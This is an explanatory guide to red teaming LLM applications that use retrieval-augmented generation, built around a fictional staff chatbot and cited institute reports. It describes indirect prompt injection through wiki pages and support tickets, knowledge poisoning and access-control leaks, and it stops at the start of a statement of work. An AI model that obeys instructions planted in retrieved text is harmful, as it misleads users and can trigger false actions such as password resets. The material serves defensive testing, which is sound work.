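# Red Teaming LLM Applications and Validating Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Software Delivery

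## What red teaming an LLM application involves, and how retrieval works

Red teaming means testing a system for harmful behaviour by acting as an attacker, or as an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident. When the system contains a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, testers can examine the model alone or the LLM application. The application is the whole deployed product, including the model and its instructions, filters, data sources, tools and user interface. Most companies rent a model and build the rest themselves, so they need to test the application.

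Many of these applications use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds documents relevant to a user's question and adds them to the model's prompt before it answers. This gives the model recent or private information without retraining. It also gives anyone who can write one of those documents some influence over the answer, and users may be able to access the documents through their questions.

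*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game used by the Prussian army in the early nineteenth century, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy. American planners kept the colours in their Cold War simulations, with red for the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the US National Security Agency began using red teams to assess the security of classified computer systems. Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018, at first to look for conventional security holes and for inputs that fooled older machine-learning models. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how the work changed after Microsoft released Bing Chat in February 2023, when models began to be built into products connected to databases, tools and outside content.

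Research has followed more slowly. Majumdar and colleagues argue that most AI red teaming still concentrates on flaws in models and neglects the systems around them. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point to a review of 168 papers. None of the 69 on conventional red teaming described an attack on an AI component. All 99 on AI red teaming did, but none covered stages such as planning the engagement or scanning for vulnerabilities. Sinha and colleagues want to treat AI red teaming as a branch of conventional red teaming, because attackers target the weakest part of a product whether or not that part is AI. Their opponents think AI differs enough from other software to need its own methods and its own bodies for reporting flaws. Sinha and colleagues' argument is stronger for a product that combines a rented model with a good deal of ordinary software.

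### The staff chatbot

Suppose a company gives its employees a chatbot that answers questions about company rules and systems. Before every conversation, the application gives the model standing instructions to answer only from company documents, name the document it relied on and decline requests for legal advice. A filter screens questions and answers for abusive content and personal data. Employees sign in, so the application receives each user's identity. The chatbot has one tool, which opens IT help desk tickets on the employee's behalf.

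The documents come from the staff handbook, the internal wiki, a shared drive and an archive of customer support tickets. Only the personnel department can edit the handbook, but any employee can edit the wiki. Folders on the shared drive have their own access rules, and only personnel staff and senior managers may open the one on salary bands. People outside the company wrote much of the text in the support tickets.

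### Validation, benchmarking, penetration testing and red teaming

Someone who validates this chatbot asks whether it does its job: whether an employee with an ordinary question about parental leave gets the right number of weeks and a pointer to the right page. NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a standard on AI testing, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes validation as ensuring that a product meets the requirements for its intended use. Nobody can validate an application, then, without knowing who will use it and for what. (Verification compares a product with the specification its builders received, which may or may not match what users need.)

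Benchmarking is for comparing models. The tester gives every model the same fixed set of prompts and scores the replies, usually by machine, as Ofcom, the British communications regulator, explains in *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024). These scores can help the company decide which model to rent, but they don't help with the salary folder, because no public set of prompts includes a question about it.

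Penetration testers test whether an attacker can get past a system's security features. In the fullest definition in NIST's glossary entry for *penetration testing*, evaluators mimic real-world attacks, often on live systems and with the tools real attackers use, and look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any single one. Against the chatbot, they might try to forge a sign-in or read the document database without going through the model.

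A red team looks for any way the application could cause harm. NIST's glossary defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* broadly, as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", and the work can include penetration testing. But a red team also looks for failures in which no security feature breaks, such as when an employee mentions suicidal thoughts and the application replies with a brisk summary of the sick-leave policy. Bullwinkel and colleagues act as harmless users as well as attackers, and consider harmful content that a user triggers by accident probably worse than the same content extracted on purpose. Red teamers write prompts for the specific application and change course as results come in, so they can find problems that nobody had listed. As Ofcom points out, this also makes the results of one exercise hard to compare with those of another.

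Testers should confirm that an LLM application's controls work under normal conditions before attacking it. Otherwise they cannot tell whether a control failed under attack or never worked. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, an online guide to securing AI systems, recommends this order for systems that act through tools.

The term "red teaming" still has no settled definition, so a company that orders a "red team exercise" has to spell out the work it expects. The US cybersecurity agency CISA defines it in *AI Red Teaming* as third-party evaluation, which would exclude Microsoft's in-house team. NIST noted in its outline that some uses of the term within AI conflict with each other and with usage in other fields. When NIST published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* in August 2026, it was still asking for comments on the definitions of testing, evaluation,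 validation and verification.

### One model in different products

The company has to test its chatbot even if the provider of the rented model has already tested the model thoroughly. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare a creative-writing assistant with a tool that summarises patients' records. The same model could run both, but an invented detail that is harmless in a short story could be dangerous in a medical file.

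The parts around the model matter as much as the application's purpose. The staff chatbot might reveal salary data if its access checks are faulty, whereas a public writing assistant has none to reveal. With the help-desk tool, a manipulated reply could go beyond text on a screen and become a ticket requesting a password reset in someone else's name. Sinha and colleagues point out that components that are safe individually can form a vulnerable system once they interact, and that a secure system can include insecure components if other controls contain them. For example, an ordinary employee cannot trick the model into reciting the salary folder if the software never passes it to the model when that employee is asking.

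### From question to answer

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the RAG pipeline into six stages: sources, ingestion and indexing, retrieval and reranking, prompt assembly, generation, and delivery of the response. For example, an employee might ask the chatbot how much parental leave the company offers.

Before anyone asks a question, software copies the documents from their four sources, extracts the text and splits it into passages, often one or a few paragraphs long. An embedding model then converts each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The application indexes each passage, along with its embedding, its source and a record of who may see it, in a collection called the document store. Splitting the text can cause errors. For example, if the leave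 entitlement and its exception for new employees end up in separate passages, the application may later retrieve one without the other.

When the question comes in, the same embedding model converts it as well, and a component called the retriever looks for the nearest passages. A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings if one pictures them as arrows:

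cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a is the embedding of the question and b is the embedding of a passage. The dot product a · b is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. The length |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of a's numbers, and |b| is calculated the same way. A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

Real embeddings usually have hundreds or thousands of numbers. Suppose these have three and the question's embedding is (2, 1, 2), whose length is 3.

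| Passage | Embedding b | a · b | Length of b | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handbook, parental leave | (3, 2, 6) | 20 | 7 | 20/21 = 0.95 |
| Wiki, a team's notes on leave | (1, 2, 2) | 8 | 3 | 8/9 = 0.89 |
| Handbook, annual leave | (2, 6, 3) | 16 | 7 | 16/21 = 0.76 |
| Wiki, resetting a network password | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 |

The retriever sorts the passages by score and keeps the top k, a number the developers choose. With k = 3, it drops the password page. The annual-leave passage ranks below the wiki notes, even though its a · b is twice as large, because the score divides a · b by length.

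The score does not measure whether a passage is true, recent or authoritative. The wiki notes would still come second even if they were four years old and wrong, because they concern the right subject. Top-k selection also always returns k passages unless the developers have set a minimum score. If the documents contain nothing on sabbaticals, a question about sabbaticals still brings back the three nearest passages.

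Some retrievers match words instead of embeddings, and some applications combine the two methods. A reranker, typically a slower model that processes the question and a passage together, can then reorder the candidates. In the chatbot, the reranker keeps the best two, the handbook passage on parental leave and the wiki notes. The retriever should already have excluded anything this employee isn't allowed to open.

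The application now assembles the prompt. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, write this step and the next as

r = G(i ⊕ D ⊕ q)

where i is the instruction, D the retrieved passages, q the text of the question, ⊕ the template that joins them, G the model and r its response. The chatbot's filter screens r, and the employee sees an answer with a link to the handbook.

Retrieved passages can alter a model's behaviour even when nobody has tampered with them. An and colleagues put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without the five most relevant paragraphs from English Wikipedia, and used another model to judge whether each reply was safe. Eight of the eleven gave unsafe replies markedly more often with retrieval. For Meta's Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe replies rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Harmful documents explain little of the rise, since the rate was still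 7.9% when the retrieved paragraphs were safe. In some of these cases the model turned harmless information into harmful advice, for example by using a passage about police GPS trackers to suggest ways of evading pursuit. In others it added its own knowledge despite being instructed to use only the documents. Attack prompts that worked on the models without retrieval failed once the researchers added it, so testing a model alone can overstate an application's risk as well as understate it.

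In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) tried to separate the causes by giving five open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: with no documents, with documents that included the answer, with documents on the same topic that lacked it, and with random harmless documents. Every model produced the most harmful replies when the documents included the answer. Random documents produced the fewest, so a longer prompt does not fully explain the effect. On-topic documents without the answer left three models at or below their usual rate and pushed two above it, one of them only slightly. An and colleagues' finding that safe documents can make a safe model unsafe therefore seems to hold for some models and not for others. The models in both studies are older, and mostly smaller, than those a company would rent in late 2026, and their percentages will not carry over.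 It is still worth copying the comparison by asking the same questions with retrieval off and then on.

### Instructions and documents in one stream

The main security problem of RAG arises in the joining step, ⊕, which combines the company's instructions, the wiki notes and the employee's question into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, traces many weaknesses of LLM applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. It compares the flaw to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, but LLM developers have no equally reliable remedy. They can label the retrieved passages as reference material and train the model to give the company's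 instructions precedence. However, the labels are only more tokens in the same sequence, and the training makes the model less likely to follow a stray instruction but doesn't rule it out. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend assuming that a model given untrusted input may produce any output.

Attackers exploit the flaw through prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types instructions meant to override the company's. This requires only access to the chat window. An employee might do it to get legal advice that the chatbot should decline to give, or to make the chatbot disclose its standing instructions.

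In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in content that the application reads, and the victim is usually someone other than the attacker. Xu and colleagues credit Greshake and colleagues with establishing this kind of attack. For example, someone might edit a company wiki's notes on leave and add a sentence telling the model to send people to an outside website to register their leave. A month later, a colleague asks about parental leave. The retriever selects the notes because they are about leave, the template adds them to the prompt, and the reply may contain the attacker's link. The colleague typed nothing unusual and has some reason to trust an answer from the company's own system. The attacker need not work there, since a customer could put the same sentence in a support ticket. The attack succeeds only if the retriever selects the passage and the model then follows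 it, so a tester who sees it fail has to find out which of the two steps stopped it.

A document can also do damage without containing instructions. If someone changes the number of weeks in the wiki notes, the model may repeat the wrong number. Xu and colleagues use "knowledge poisoning" for inserting malicious content before retrieval, whereas in NIST's taxonomy "data poisoning" means tampering with a model's training data. In RAG testing, poisoning means adding or altering documents so that the application retrieves them and gives a wrong or harmful answer, or no answer, whether or not the text contains instructions.

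## Scoping the test and ranking the risks

A tester who knows how the staff chatbot works can think of far more attacks than the company will pay to test. Someone could hide instructions in a support ticket, change a number in the wiki, ask for the salary bands, or flood the chatbot with questions until it stops responding. Before attacking anything, the team lists the application's components, identifies the harm that could result, and ranks the risks so it can test the worst first.

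### Taking the inventory

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) instructs testers to start with diagrams of the system and its network and trace how text flows into and out of the model, to find out whether someone who controlled the model's output could use it to attack anything else. The chatbot's output goes to the employee's screen and to the help desk's ticketing system. The ticketing system is the bigger worry because help desk staff act on what arrives there. If the application also ran code that the model wrote, or sent the model's queries to a database, the testers would have to trace those routes too.

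The team then lists the sources the model reads and records who can write to each one, as well as who can read it.

| Source | Who can write to it | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff handbook | Personnel department | All employees |
| Internal wiki | All employees | All employees |
| Shared drive | Depends on the folder | Depends on the folder |
| Support tickets | Customers and support staff | All employees |

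The list of people should include more than the chatbot's users, because customers write some of the tickets. It covers ordinary employees, personnel staff, senior managers, customers, and the administrator who decides which folders the software copies. The institute also wants testers to record existing filters, standing instructions, any limits on the number of requests, plug-in permissions and versions, and earlier test results. If separate models write the search query, draft the answer and check it, each needs its own entry, noting whether the company rents it, adapted it from open-source software or built it. The team should also record the exact model version, because providers sometimes replace the model behind an unchanged product name, and the old test results may then no longer apply.

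Finally, the inventory covers environments. Most companies have a production system that employees use, a staging copy for final checks, and a development version. These can differ in ways that affect the test. For example, staging may lack the support tickets that are in production.

### Working back from the harm

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe how Microsoft's red team breaks every possible failure into five parts. The system is the application under test, the actor is the person the testers imitate, and the techniques are what that person does. The weakness is the flaw that makes the failure possible, and the impact is the resulting harm. For each technique, the testers also record the stage of the attack it serves and the exact steps for reproducing it. Where they can, they use the names in MITRE ATT&CK and MITRE ATLAS, two public catalogues of attack methods.

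Their example is an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer (the actor) sends a message containing hidden instructions (the technique). The model has trouble telling instructions from data (the weakness), so the assistant shows the user a malicious link, and a click on it may expose the user's data or install malware (the impact). The same five parts can describe an accident, because the actor need not mean any harm. Here are one attack and one accident for the staff chatbot:

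| Part | Attack | Accident |
|---|---|---|
| System | Chatbot with its help desk tool | Chatbot |
| Actor | A customer | A new employee |
| Technique | Hidden instructions in a support ticket | None: an ordinary question about parental leave |
| Weakness | The model follows the instructions, and the tool doesn't ask the employee to confirm | The software split the leave entitlement from its exception for new staff |
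| Impact | The help desk resets a password at an attacker's request | The employee plans leave that the company will refuse |

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting with impact, the last part of the model, and working backwards to the ways someone could cause it. They find this produces more useful results than starting from a collection of attacks.

Suppose the harm is that an ordinary employee learns the salary bands. The retriever might fail to check who is asking. The document store might hold an outdated copy of the salary folder's access rules. A manager might have pasted the salary table into the wiki, where those rules don't apply. Or an attacker might plant instructions that, when a senior manager uses the chatbot, make it copy salary figures into a help desk ticket that others can read. Only the last path involves tricking the model, so a team that started with a list of clever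 prompts could easily miss the other three.

To find likely harms, Bullwinkel and colleagues consider what the system can do and where people use it. Attackers can exploit some capabilities. A small model may not understand base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits, so testing it with encoded instructions would waste time. A larger model may decode the instructions and follow them. In tests of Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the larger ones were generally better at following users' instructions, which may also make them more likely to follow instructions that go against their safety training. A company that rents a leading model in late 2026 should assume the model can read any common encoding, so it can rule out more tests by looking at the limits of the application than those of the model. The chatbot cannot browse the web or run code, so the team can skip every attack that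 needs either.

Real attacks can pass through several components. In one Microsoft operation, testers used prompts in a language with little training data to discover the names of internal functions. They then used indirect prompt injection to make the application write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract users' private data. A test plan organized by component might have missed this combination.

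This method depends on people anticipating the harm, which Bullwinkel and colleagues admit is often hard. The Japan AI Safety Institute tries to compensate by involving more kinds of people. Testers explain the possible attacks, IT and security staff estimate how feasible each one is and its effect on the system, and the product's managers and the risk department estimate the harm to the business. The institute also recommends inventing typical users, such as a new employee who believes whatever the chatbot answers.

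### What retrieval adds to the list

Some of the harms on the list would exist without any documents. Xu and colleagues count a risk as a RAG risk if external knowledge carries the threat, gives the attacker a way in that a prompt-only model would not offer, or makes an existing threat materially worse by letting it persist, transfer or reach more people. An employee who talks the chatbot into giving legal advice is exploiting a general weakness of language models. If the employee puts the same words in the wiki, where they affect colleagues for months, the attack becomes a RAG risk.

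Xu and colleagues separated RAG risks from general model risks to decide which studies belonged in their survey. A company can use the same distinction to divide its testing work. It has to test for the RAG risks itself, but it may need less time for the general ones because the model's provider has probably tested for them.

The rule doesn't clearly cover at least one case. An and colleagues found that harmless documents can make some models give more unsafe replies. No attacker is involved, and it isn't obvious that the threat persists longer or spreads further. But retrieval causes the change, so the company should test for it whatever label it uses.

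For attacks that do pass through external knowledge, Xu and colleagues distinguish four surfaces, meaning places where an attacker can act:

- **Poisoned knowledge.** The attacker acts before retrieval, as with the changed number of weeks in the wiki notes.
- **Manipulated retrieval.** The attacker alters the query, the ranking or the retriever itself so that the wrong passages reach the model. A tampered embedding model could do this without any change to the documents.
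- **Exploited context.** Retrieved text acts as instructions, as in indirect prompt injection.
- **Extracted knowledge.** The attacker asks questions to recover protected content, or merely to learn whether a certain document is in the store. If the chatbot's answers reveal that a file on redundancies exists, that may be damaging enough.

One attack can involve several surfaces. The hidden instructions in a support ticket enter as poisoned knowledge and then cause harm as exploited context. Xu and colleagues classify each study by the first surface its central attack acts on and record the others as secondary. Testers should keep both the primary and secondary labels, because the company could stop this attack either by screening tickets or by limiting what the model can do with them.

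OWASP AI Exchange divides the pipeline by component instead, into five layers: ingestion, indexing, retrieval, prompt assembly and output. The surfaces help a tester think of attacks, while the layers show which part of the software to examine and which team to talk to. They do not match one to one:

| Layer | Surfaces | What to find out about the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | Poisoned knowledge | Whether a customer's text enters the store without review |
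| Indexing | Poisoned knowledge, extracted knowledge | Whether each passage keeps the access rules of its folder |
| Retrieval | Manipulated retrieval, extracted knowledge | Whether the software checks the employee's identity before it selects passages |
| Prompt assembly | Exploited context | Whether the template marks retrieved text as reference material |
| Output | Exploited context, extracted knowledge | Whether anything checks links, personal data and help desk requests |

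Extracted knowledge appears in three rows because an attacker may be able to exploit a mistake in any of them by typing a question. A company that tested only its output filter could miss that the software had mistakenly indexed the salary folder months earlier.

Xu and colleagues also label attacks by what the attacker wants. An attack on integrity changes answers or actions, an attack on availability makes the application refuse or fail, and an attack on confidentiality reveals protected content. They separate attacks on questions known in advance from attacks on a range of future questions. This affects how many questions the tester needs to ask. To find out whether a poisoned page changes the answer to one question about leave, the tester can ask that question. If the page is meant to distort everything the chatbot says about a supplier, the tester needs a sample of the questions employees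 might ask about that supplier.

### Seven risks and their scores

The Japan AI Safety Institute first published its guide in September 2024. It then carried out a red team exercise on an LLM application with RAG and added the results in March 2025. The application was much like the staff chatbot. Employees asked it questions about their security work, and it retrieved passages from an internal database containing company know-how and personal information.

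In an annex to the guide, the Japan AI Safety Institute works through the development of risk scenarios, the sixth of the guide's fifteen steps. The team maps the flow of information, identifies what it needs to protect and decides how strict to be on each of several safety criteria. In the exercise, the team rated security high because the database held confidential documents. It rated privacy medium because the company allowed some personal information in the database but banned the most sensitive kinds. It also rated control of harmful output high, but the application could not refuse all questions about hacking because employees sometimes needed that information for their jobs.

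Fairness and unintended use rated low because only employees used the application and its output did not go directly to customers. The institute set both aside when it ranked the scenarios. This seems to conflict with the main guide, which requires risk scenarios to cover all seven criteria relevant to red teaming, including these two. A company whose chatbot answers questions about leave, pay and discipline would have less reason to rate fairness low.

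The team then scored each scenario from 1 to 3 for feasibility and again for impact. These are the institute's criteria in shortened form:

| Score | Feasibility of the attack | Impact on the system |
|---|---|---|
| High (3) | Needs no special knowledge; known methods and common tools will do | The whole system stops, confidential information leaks directly, or many users suffer |
| Medium (2) | Needs basic technical knowledge and a modified method or custom tool | Some functions stop for a time, or information leaks in part |
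| Low (1) | Needs advanced expertise, a new method or special privileges | Minor faults, or exposure of information that is not confidential |

The overall score is the sum:

overall risk = feasibility + impact

The total runs from 2 to 6. A total of 5 or 6 is high and calls for a fix in the current system. A total of 3 or 4 is medium, and the fix can wait until the system's next replacement. A total of 2 is low and requires no action. The institute presents the calculation as an example and invites organisations to use their own.

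The next table gives the seven scenarios with the institute's ratings. The sums come from applying its formula to those ratings.

| Risk scenario | Impact | Feasibility | Sum | Institute's overall rating | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-1: A malicious prompt leaks confidential information or causes improper behaviour | High | High | 6 | High | Yes |
| R-2: Someone adds malicious data to the database and manipulates the answers | High | Medium | 5 | High | Yes |
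| R-3: A denial-of-service attack slows or stops the system and drives up its costs | High | Medium to high | 5–6 | High | Yes |
| R-4: Improper input produces discriminatory, false or otherwise harmful replies | Medium | Medium | 4 | Medium to high | Yes |
| R-5: Rights to use the model and rights to the documents do not match, so users see documents they may not open | High | Low | 4 | Medium to low | No |
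| R-6: An administrator uploads a document that users should not see | High | High | 6 | High | Yes |
| R-7: Garbled or mistaken input makes the output unstable | Medium | Medium | 4 | Medium | Yes |

The list is useful partly because it includes mistakes as well as attacks. An administrator's carelessness alone can cause R-6, and a typing error can start R-7.

The formula is crude. It gives a 4 both to a difficult attack that would leak every confidential document and to an easy attack that causes a brief slowdown, though most companies would not treat these as equal. The scores are also based on estimates made before anyone has attacked the system. R-6 began with high ratings on both scales, but after the tests the institute rated the matching weakness medium on both. A team can use the scores to decide where to begin, as long as it revises them when results come in.

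### The risk that went untested

The institute tested every scenario except R-5, which describes one of the most obvious dangers of RAG. The reason for leaving it out is easy to miss in the English edition of the annex, which translates the seven scenarios but leaves the full scoring table in Japanese.

According to that table, the institute seems to have rated R-5's feasibility medium to high at first, because a user could exploit the mismatch in rights. It then lowered the rating to low, "because access rights are not managed in this environment" (translated from the Japanese). The overall rating fell from high to "medium to low", with a note that the team had postponed the scenario. Comments dated 27 January record corrections to feasibility ratings, and another from that day sets the testing threshold at medium or above.

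The decision does not follow from the institute's rules. High impact (3) and low feasibility (1) add up to 4, which is medium and meets the threshold. The institute tested R-7, which also scored 4. The threshold could exclude only a scenario with the lowest score on both scales, and none of the seven scored that low.

The reason for the low rating is also doubtful. The rating may be based on the idea that a mismatch requires two sets of rights. If the database has no rules about who may read which document, there are none to get around, and R-5 as worded cannot happen. But then every user can reach every document, including confidential ones, just by asking. By the institute's criteria that attack is highly feasible, since it takes no special knowledge or unusual tools, so the missing access control doesn't make the harm unlikely.

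A better defence of the omission is that if the company means every document in the database to be open to every user, the remaining danger is that someone uploads the wrong document. That risk is R-6, which the institute did test. The results partly support this defence. The institute published the final report of the exercise in Japanese, as a supplement to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド* (2025), the Japanese edition of the guide. The report lists seven attacks that succeeded or may have succeeded, and links four of them to R-5 even though nobody had tested R-5 directly. The application handled documents marked confidential like any others, so users without the right to read them might obtain their contents by asking related questions.

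The scenario for these tests started with a confidential document that an administrator had registered in the database by mistake. The results show what can happen after such a mistake but don't measure how often administrators make one.

The institute then recommended access controls based on each document's confidentiality level. Once a company installs them, it has two sets of rights that can conflict, and R-5 fully applies. A sounder entry in the plan would have recorded that R-5 did not apply yet, that R-6 covered the exposure for now, and that the team must test R-5 as soon as the application has access rules.

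The staff chatbot already has such rules, because the shared drive restricts the salary folder. A leak would expose confidential information directly, so its impact is 3. Until tests show that the rules work, the team should assume that any employee could cause the leak by typing a question, so its feasibility is also 3. R-5's total of 6 puts it at the top of the chatbot's list.

### From risks to planned attacks

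A risk scenario names a harm but doesn't specify how to test for it, so in the guide's seventh step testers turn it into attack scenarios. Each one specifies the environment, the point of entry and the combination of techniques. The institute divides an attack into three stages: getting malicious input past the first checks or into a document, getting the model to produce the harmful output, and getting that output past the final checks to where it does damage.

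For the chatbot's salary folder, the testers would check whether a salary passage can reach the prompt when an ordinary employee asks a question, whether the model then repeats the figures, and whether the output filter lets them through. Testing each stage separately shows which defences work. If only the filter stops the leak, the employee sees nothing wrong, but the company has a serious fault in its retriever and only one working defence.

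In the exercise, seven risks became 21 attack scenarios and 70 written procedures. Dropping R-5 removed three scenarios and left 61 procedures. The testers also ran 12 procedures that they modified or extended along the way and 27 new ones. The planned procedures produced four of the seven actual or possible successes, the modified ones produced one, and the new ones produced two. Seven results are too few to show which approach works better, but the testers would have missed nearly half of them if they had kept strictly to their plan. A schedule should therefore leave time for ideas that come up during the work.

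### Access, environments and gaps

How much the testers can learn depends on what the company lets them see. In black-box testing, they know nothing about the system's internals, much like an outside attacker. In white-box testing, they have its design and settings. The Japanese guide classifies grey-box testing, in which they have some of this information, as a special case of white-box testing.

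The company can make this choice separately for each component. It rents its model, so its testers can normally only send prompts and read replies. But it controls the document store, retriever, template and filters, and can open all of them to the testers. It should at least let them see which passages the retriever selected for each question, so that they can tell which step stopped a failed attack. White-box access is also realistic for a staff chatbot, where a likely attacker is an employee who already knows how the wiki works and may know the people who built the application.

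Contracts with outside providers also limit testing. In the Japanese edition of the annex, the Japan AI Safety Institute marks commercial services as suitable for black-box tests only and rules out denial-of-service attacks on them. A company that uses a provider's model may therefore be able to test R-3 only in part, for example by checking that its own limit on requests per user works.

Testing in production gives the most realistic results, but it can slow the service, set off alarms and leave poisoned documents where employees will find them. The institute suggests using staging or development when production is too risky, and warns that results may differ. With RAG, many of the differences come from the data. If staging contains only the handbook and the wiki, testers can't learn anything there about the salary folder, even if the software is identical to production. The company could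 plant poisoned pages in a staging copy of the document store and use test accounts in production to check who can read which documents.

The team must also agree on how much proof it needs. It can show that an attack might work, gather evidence that it probably would, or carry out the attack in full. The institute did not always carry out attacks in full, so it writes of attacks that succeeded "or may have succeeded".

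Whatever the team chooses, parts of the application will go untested, and the report on the exercise has to name them. The institute's final report includes a general warning that other weaknesses may exist. It calls the system generally robust and finds no high-risk weakness. Its list of scenarios and a note mark the R-5 attacks, which concern access rights, as postponed, but neither gives a reason. The executive summary does not mention these attacks, so a manager who read only the summary would not learn that the testers had skipped them.

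For the staff chatbot, a statement of coverage might look like this:

| Part | What the testers did | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Wiki | Planted test pages in staging | Attachments |
| Shared drive | Asked questions as an ordinary employee and as personnel staff | Senior managers' accounts |
| Support tickets | Nothing | The whole archive, because staging has no copy |
| Help desk tool | Opened tickets in staging | What help desk staff do with them |
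| Rented model | Sent prompts and read replies | Denial of service, which the provider's terms forbid |

The support tickets belong among the findings, next to the attacks that succeeded, because nobody knows what happens when a ticket contains instructions. The team can score this gap like any other risk. Feasibility is 3 because sending a ticket takes no technical skill, and impact is 3 because a false password reset could expose confidential files. The entry should state who is responsible for getting a copy of the archive into staging and the date by which the testers will have it. If the company wants to release the chatbot before then, it can leave the tickets out of the document store.

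## Who does the testing, and on what terms

Once the company has its list of attacks, it has to find people to carry them out. It can use its own employees, hire a consultancy for a few weeks, subscribe to a platform that generates attacks automatically, or offer rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. The testers may see confidential documents and will try to make the application misbehave, so the company should put the terms in writing even when they are its own employees.

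### Employees, consultants, platforms and bounties

An internal team can inspect the retriever, ask the developers why a filter exists, and test again the day after a change. But its members may share the developers' assumptions. If everyone in the company believes the salary folder is restricted, the team may not think to ask the chatbot about it.

Ofcom found no company that publishes the full cost of a red team exercise, so it estimated the effort for a fictional one. A large social media service, used mainly by children, wants to know whether its new chatbot will produce content that promotes eating disorders. The team writes prompts by hand, uses a language model to vary them until it has 10,000, and sorts the replies with automatic classifiers. The work takes twelve people, including an outside expert on eating disorders, and 143 person-days:

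| Phase | AI specialist | Harm specialist | Technologists | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling the team | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Setting objectives and scope | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| Developing scenarios | 7 | 7 | 7 | 21 |
| Running the attacks | 5 | 0 | 50 | 55 |
| Analysing the results | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Writing the report | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 38 | 33 | 72 | 143 |

At an assumed $1,000 a day, the labour would cost $143,000. Ofcom leaves out the cost of fixing what the team finds and the cost of computing, which it expects to be minor for most services. It also assumes that this is the service's first exercise and that later ones will be cheaper. The total is only a rough guide for the staff chatbot, which produces no images but has several harms to test instead of one, so the proportions are more useful for planning. The team spends 88 of the 143 days on work other than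 attacking, and a budget that covers only the attacks will run out before anyone has analysed the results.

A consultancy on a fixed-term contract brings skills the company lacks and has no attachment to the design. Ofcom considers outside testers particularly useful for small companies and for harms that require specialist knowledge. Their main limitation is time, since consultants leave after a few weeks and a real attacker may keep trying for months. Consultants need at least a test account for each kind of user and access to the retriever's logs. Reliable prices are scarce. According to Ofcom, OpenAI apparently paid about $100 an hour to 50 experts who each spent 10 to 40 hours testing GPT-4, or $50,000 to $200,000 for their time. Testing a company's application would take fewer people than testing a model.

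An automated platform can send thousands of attacks and repeat them after every change, but it tends to miss harms that depend on the business. Someone has to configure it with facts such as that salary bands are secret or that a help desk ticket can lead to a password reset. Its scoring can also be wrong. One model developer told Ofcom that its classifiers had flagged innocent pictures of belly buttons as sexual. The platform needs a connection to the application and an account for each role. Toolradar's buyer's guide, *Best AI Red Teaming Tools in 2026* (2026), lists several tools with free open-source versions and several enterprise platforms with no public prices. The company also pays for the model calls that the tests make, whichever tool it uses.

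In a bug bounty, the company pays outsiders for each flaw they report. Snap ran one for its generative AI features through the agency HackerOne, starting with about a hundred descriptions of images that the features should not produce. Ofcom quotes a member of Snap's AI safety team as saying that many of the hackers knew little about AI but got past the filters through creativity and persistence. Hackers paid only for successes have little reason to record their failures, so the company learns little from a bounty about how well its defences work in general. Outsiders would also need employee accounts to attack the staff chatbot. A bounty open only to the company's own staff would avoid this. The cost depends on how many valid reports come in and how long someone spends checking the rest.

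For the staff chatbot, the company could hire a consultancy before the first release, then have an internal team rerun the tests with an automated tool whenever the application changes. A bounty makes more sense once the company has fixed the flaws that are easy to find.

### Preparing the exercise

The Japan AI Safety Institute devotes the first five of its fifteen steps to preparation. In step 1, the manager responsible for the application, or the security department, writes a proposal that gives the purpose, target system, test outline, schedule, team and estimated cost. Senior executives approve the proposal, which helps later when the testers report a flaw and fixing it would delay the release.

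In step 2, the manager secures the budget, people and tools. The institute wants every red team to include someone who plans and conducts attacks and someone who knows the AI system. If the company lacks the attack skills, it can hire them, but a consultancy cannot easily replace the person who knows the system. The company therefore has to free up some of its own developers' time even if it outsources the attacks.

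The team writes the detailed plan in step 3, using the inventory of components and access rights. The institute advises planning the later steps too. For the chatbot, that includes getting the missing support tickets into staging.

Step 4 is to prepare the environment. The team issues accounts, grants access rights, arranges for logs and tells the people whose systems the test may affect. A red team can set off many alerts, so the institute allows it to ask staff to switch off monitoring, exclude the test from it, or ignore the alerts. Switching off monitoring is the worst of these options because it would hide a real attack that happened at the same time and prevent the company from learning whether its monitoring would have noticed the testers. Security staff can instead leave monitoring on and label alerts from the test accounts.

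In step 5, the team agrees on whom to contact if something breaks or if it finds a critical weakness. The institute wants the team to report critical weaknesses immediately, without waiting for the written report. If a tester discovers on the second day that any employee can read the salary bands in production, the company needs to close that access the same day.

### The statement of work

The contract with a consultancy normally includes a statement of work, which sets out what the firm will do. Its rules of engagement define what the testers may and may not do along the way. An internal team can use the same document without the commercial terms. This is how the company might fill it in for the staff chatbot, with invented figures:

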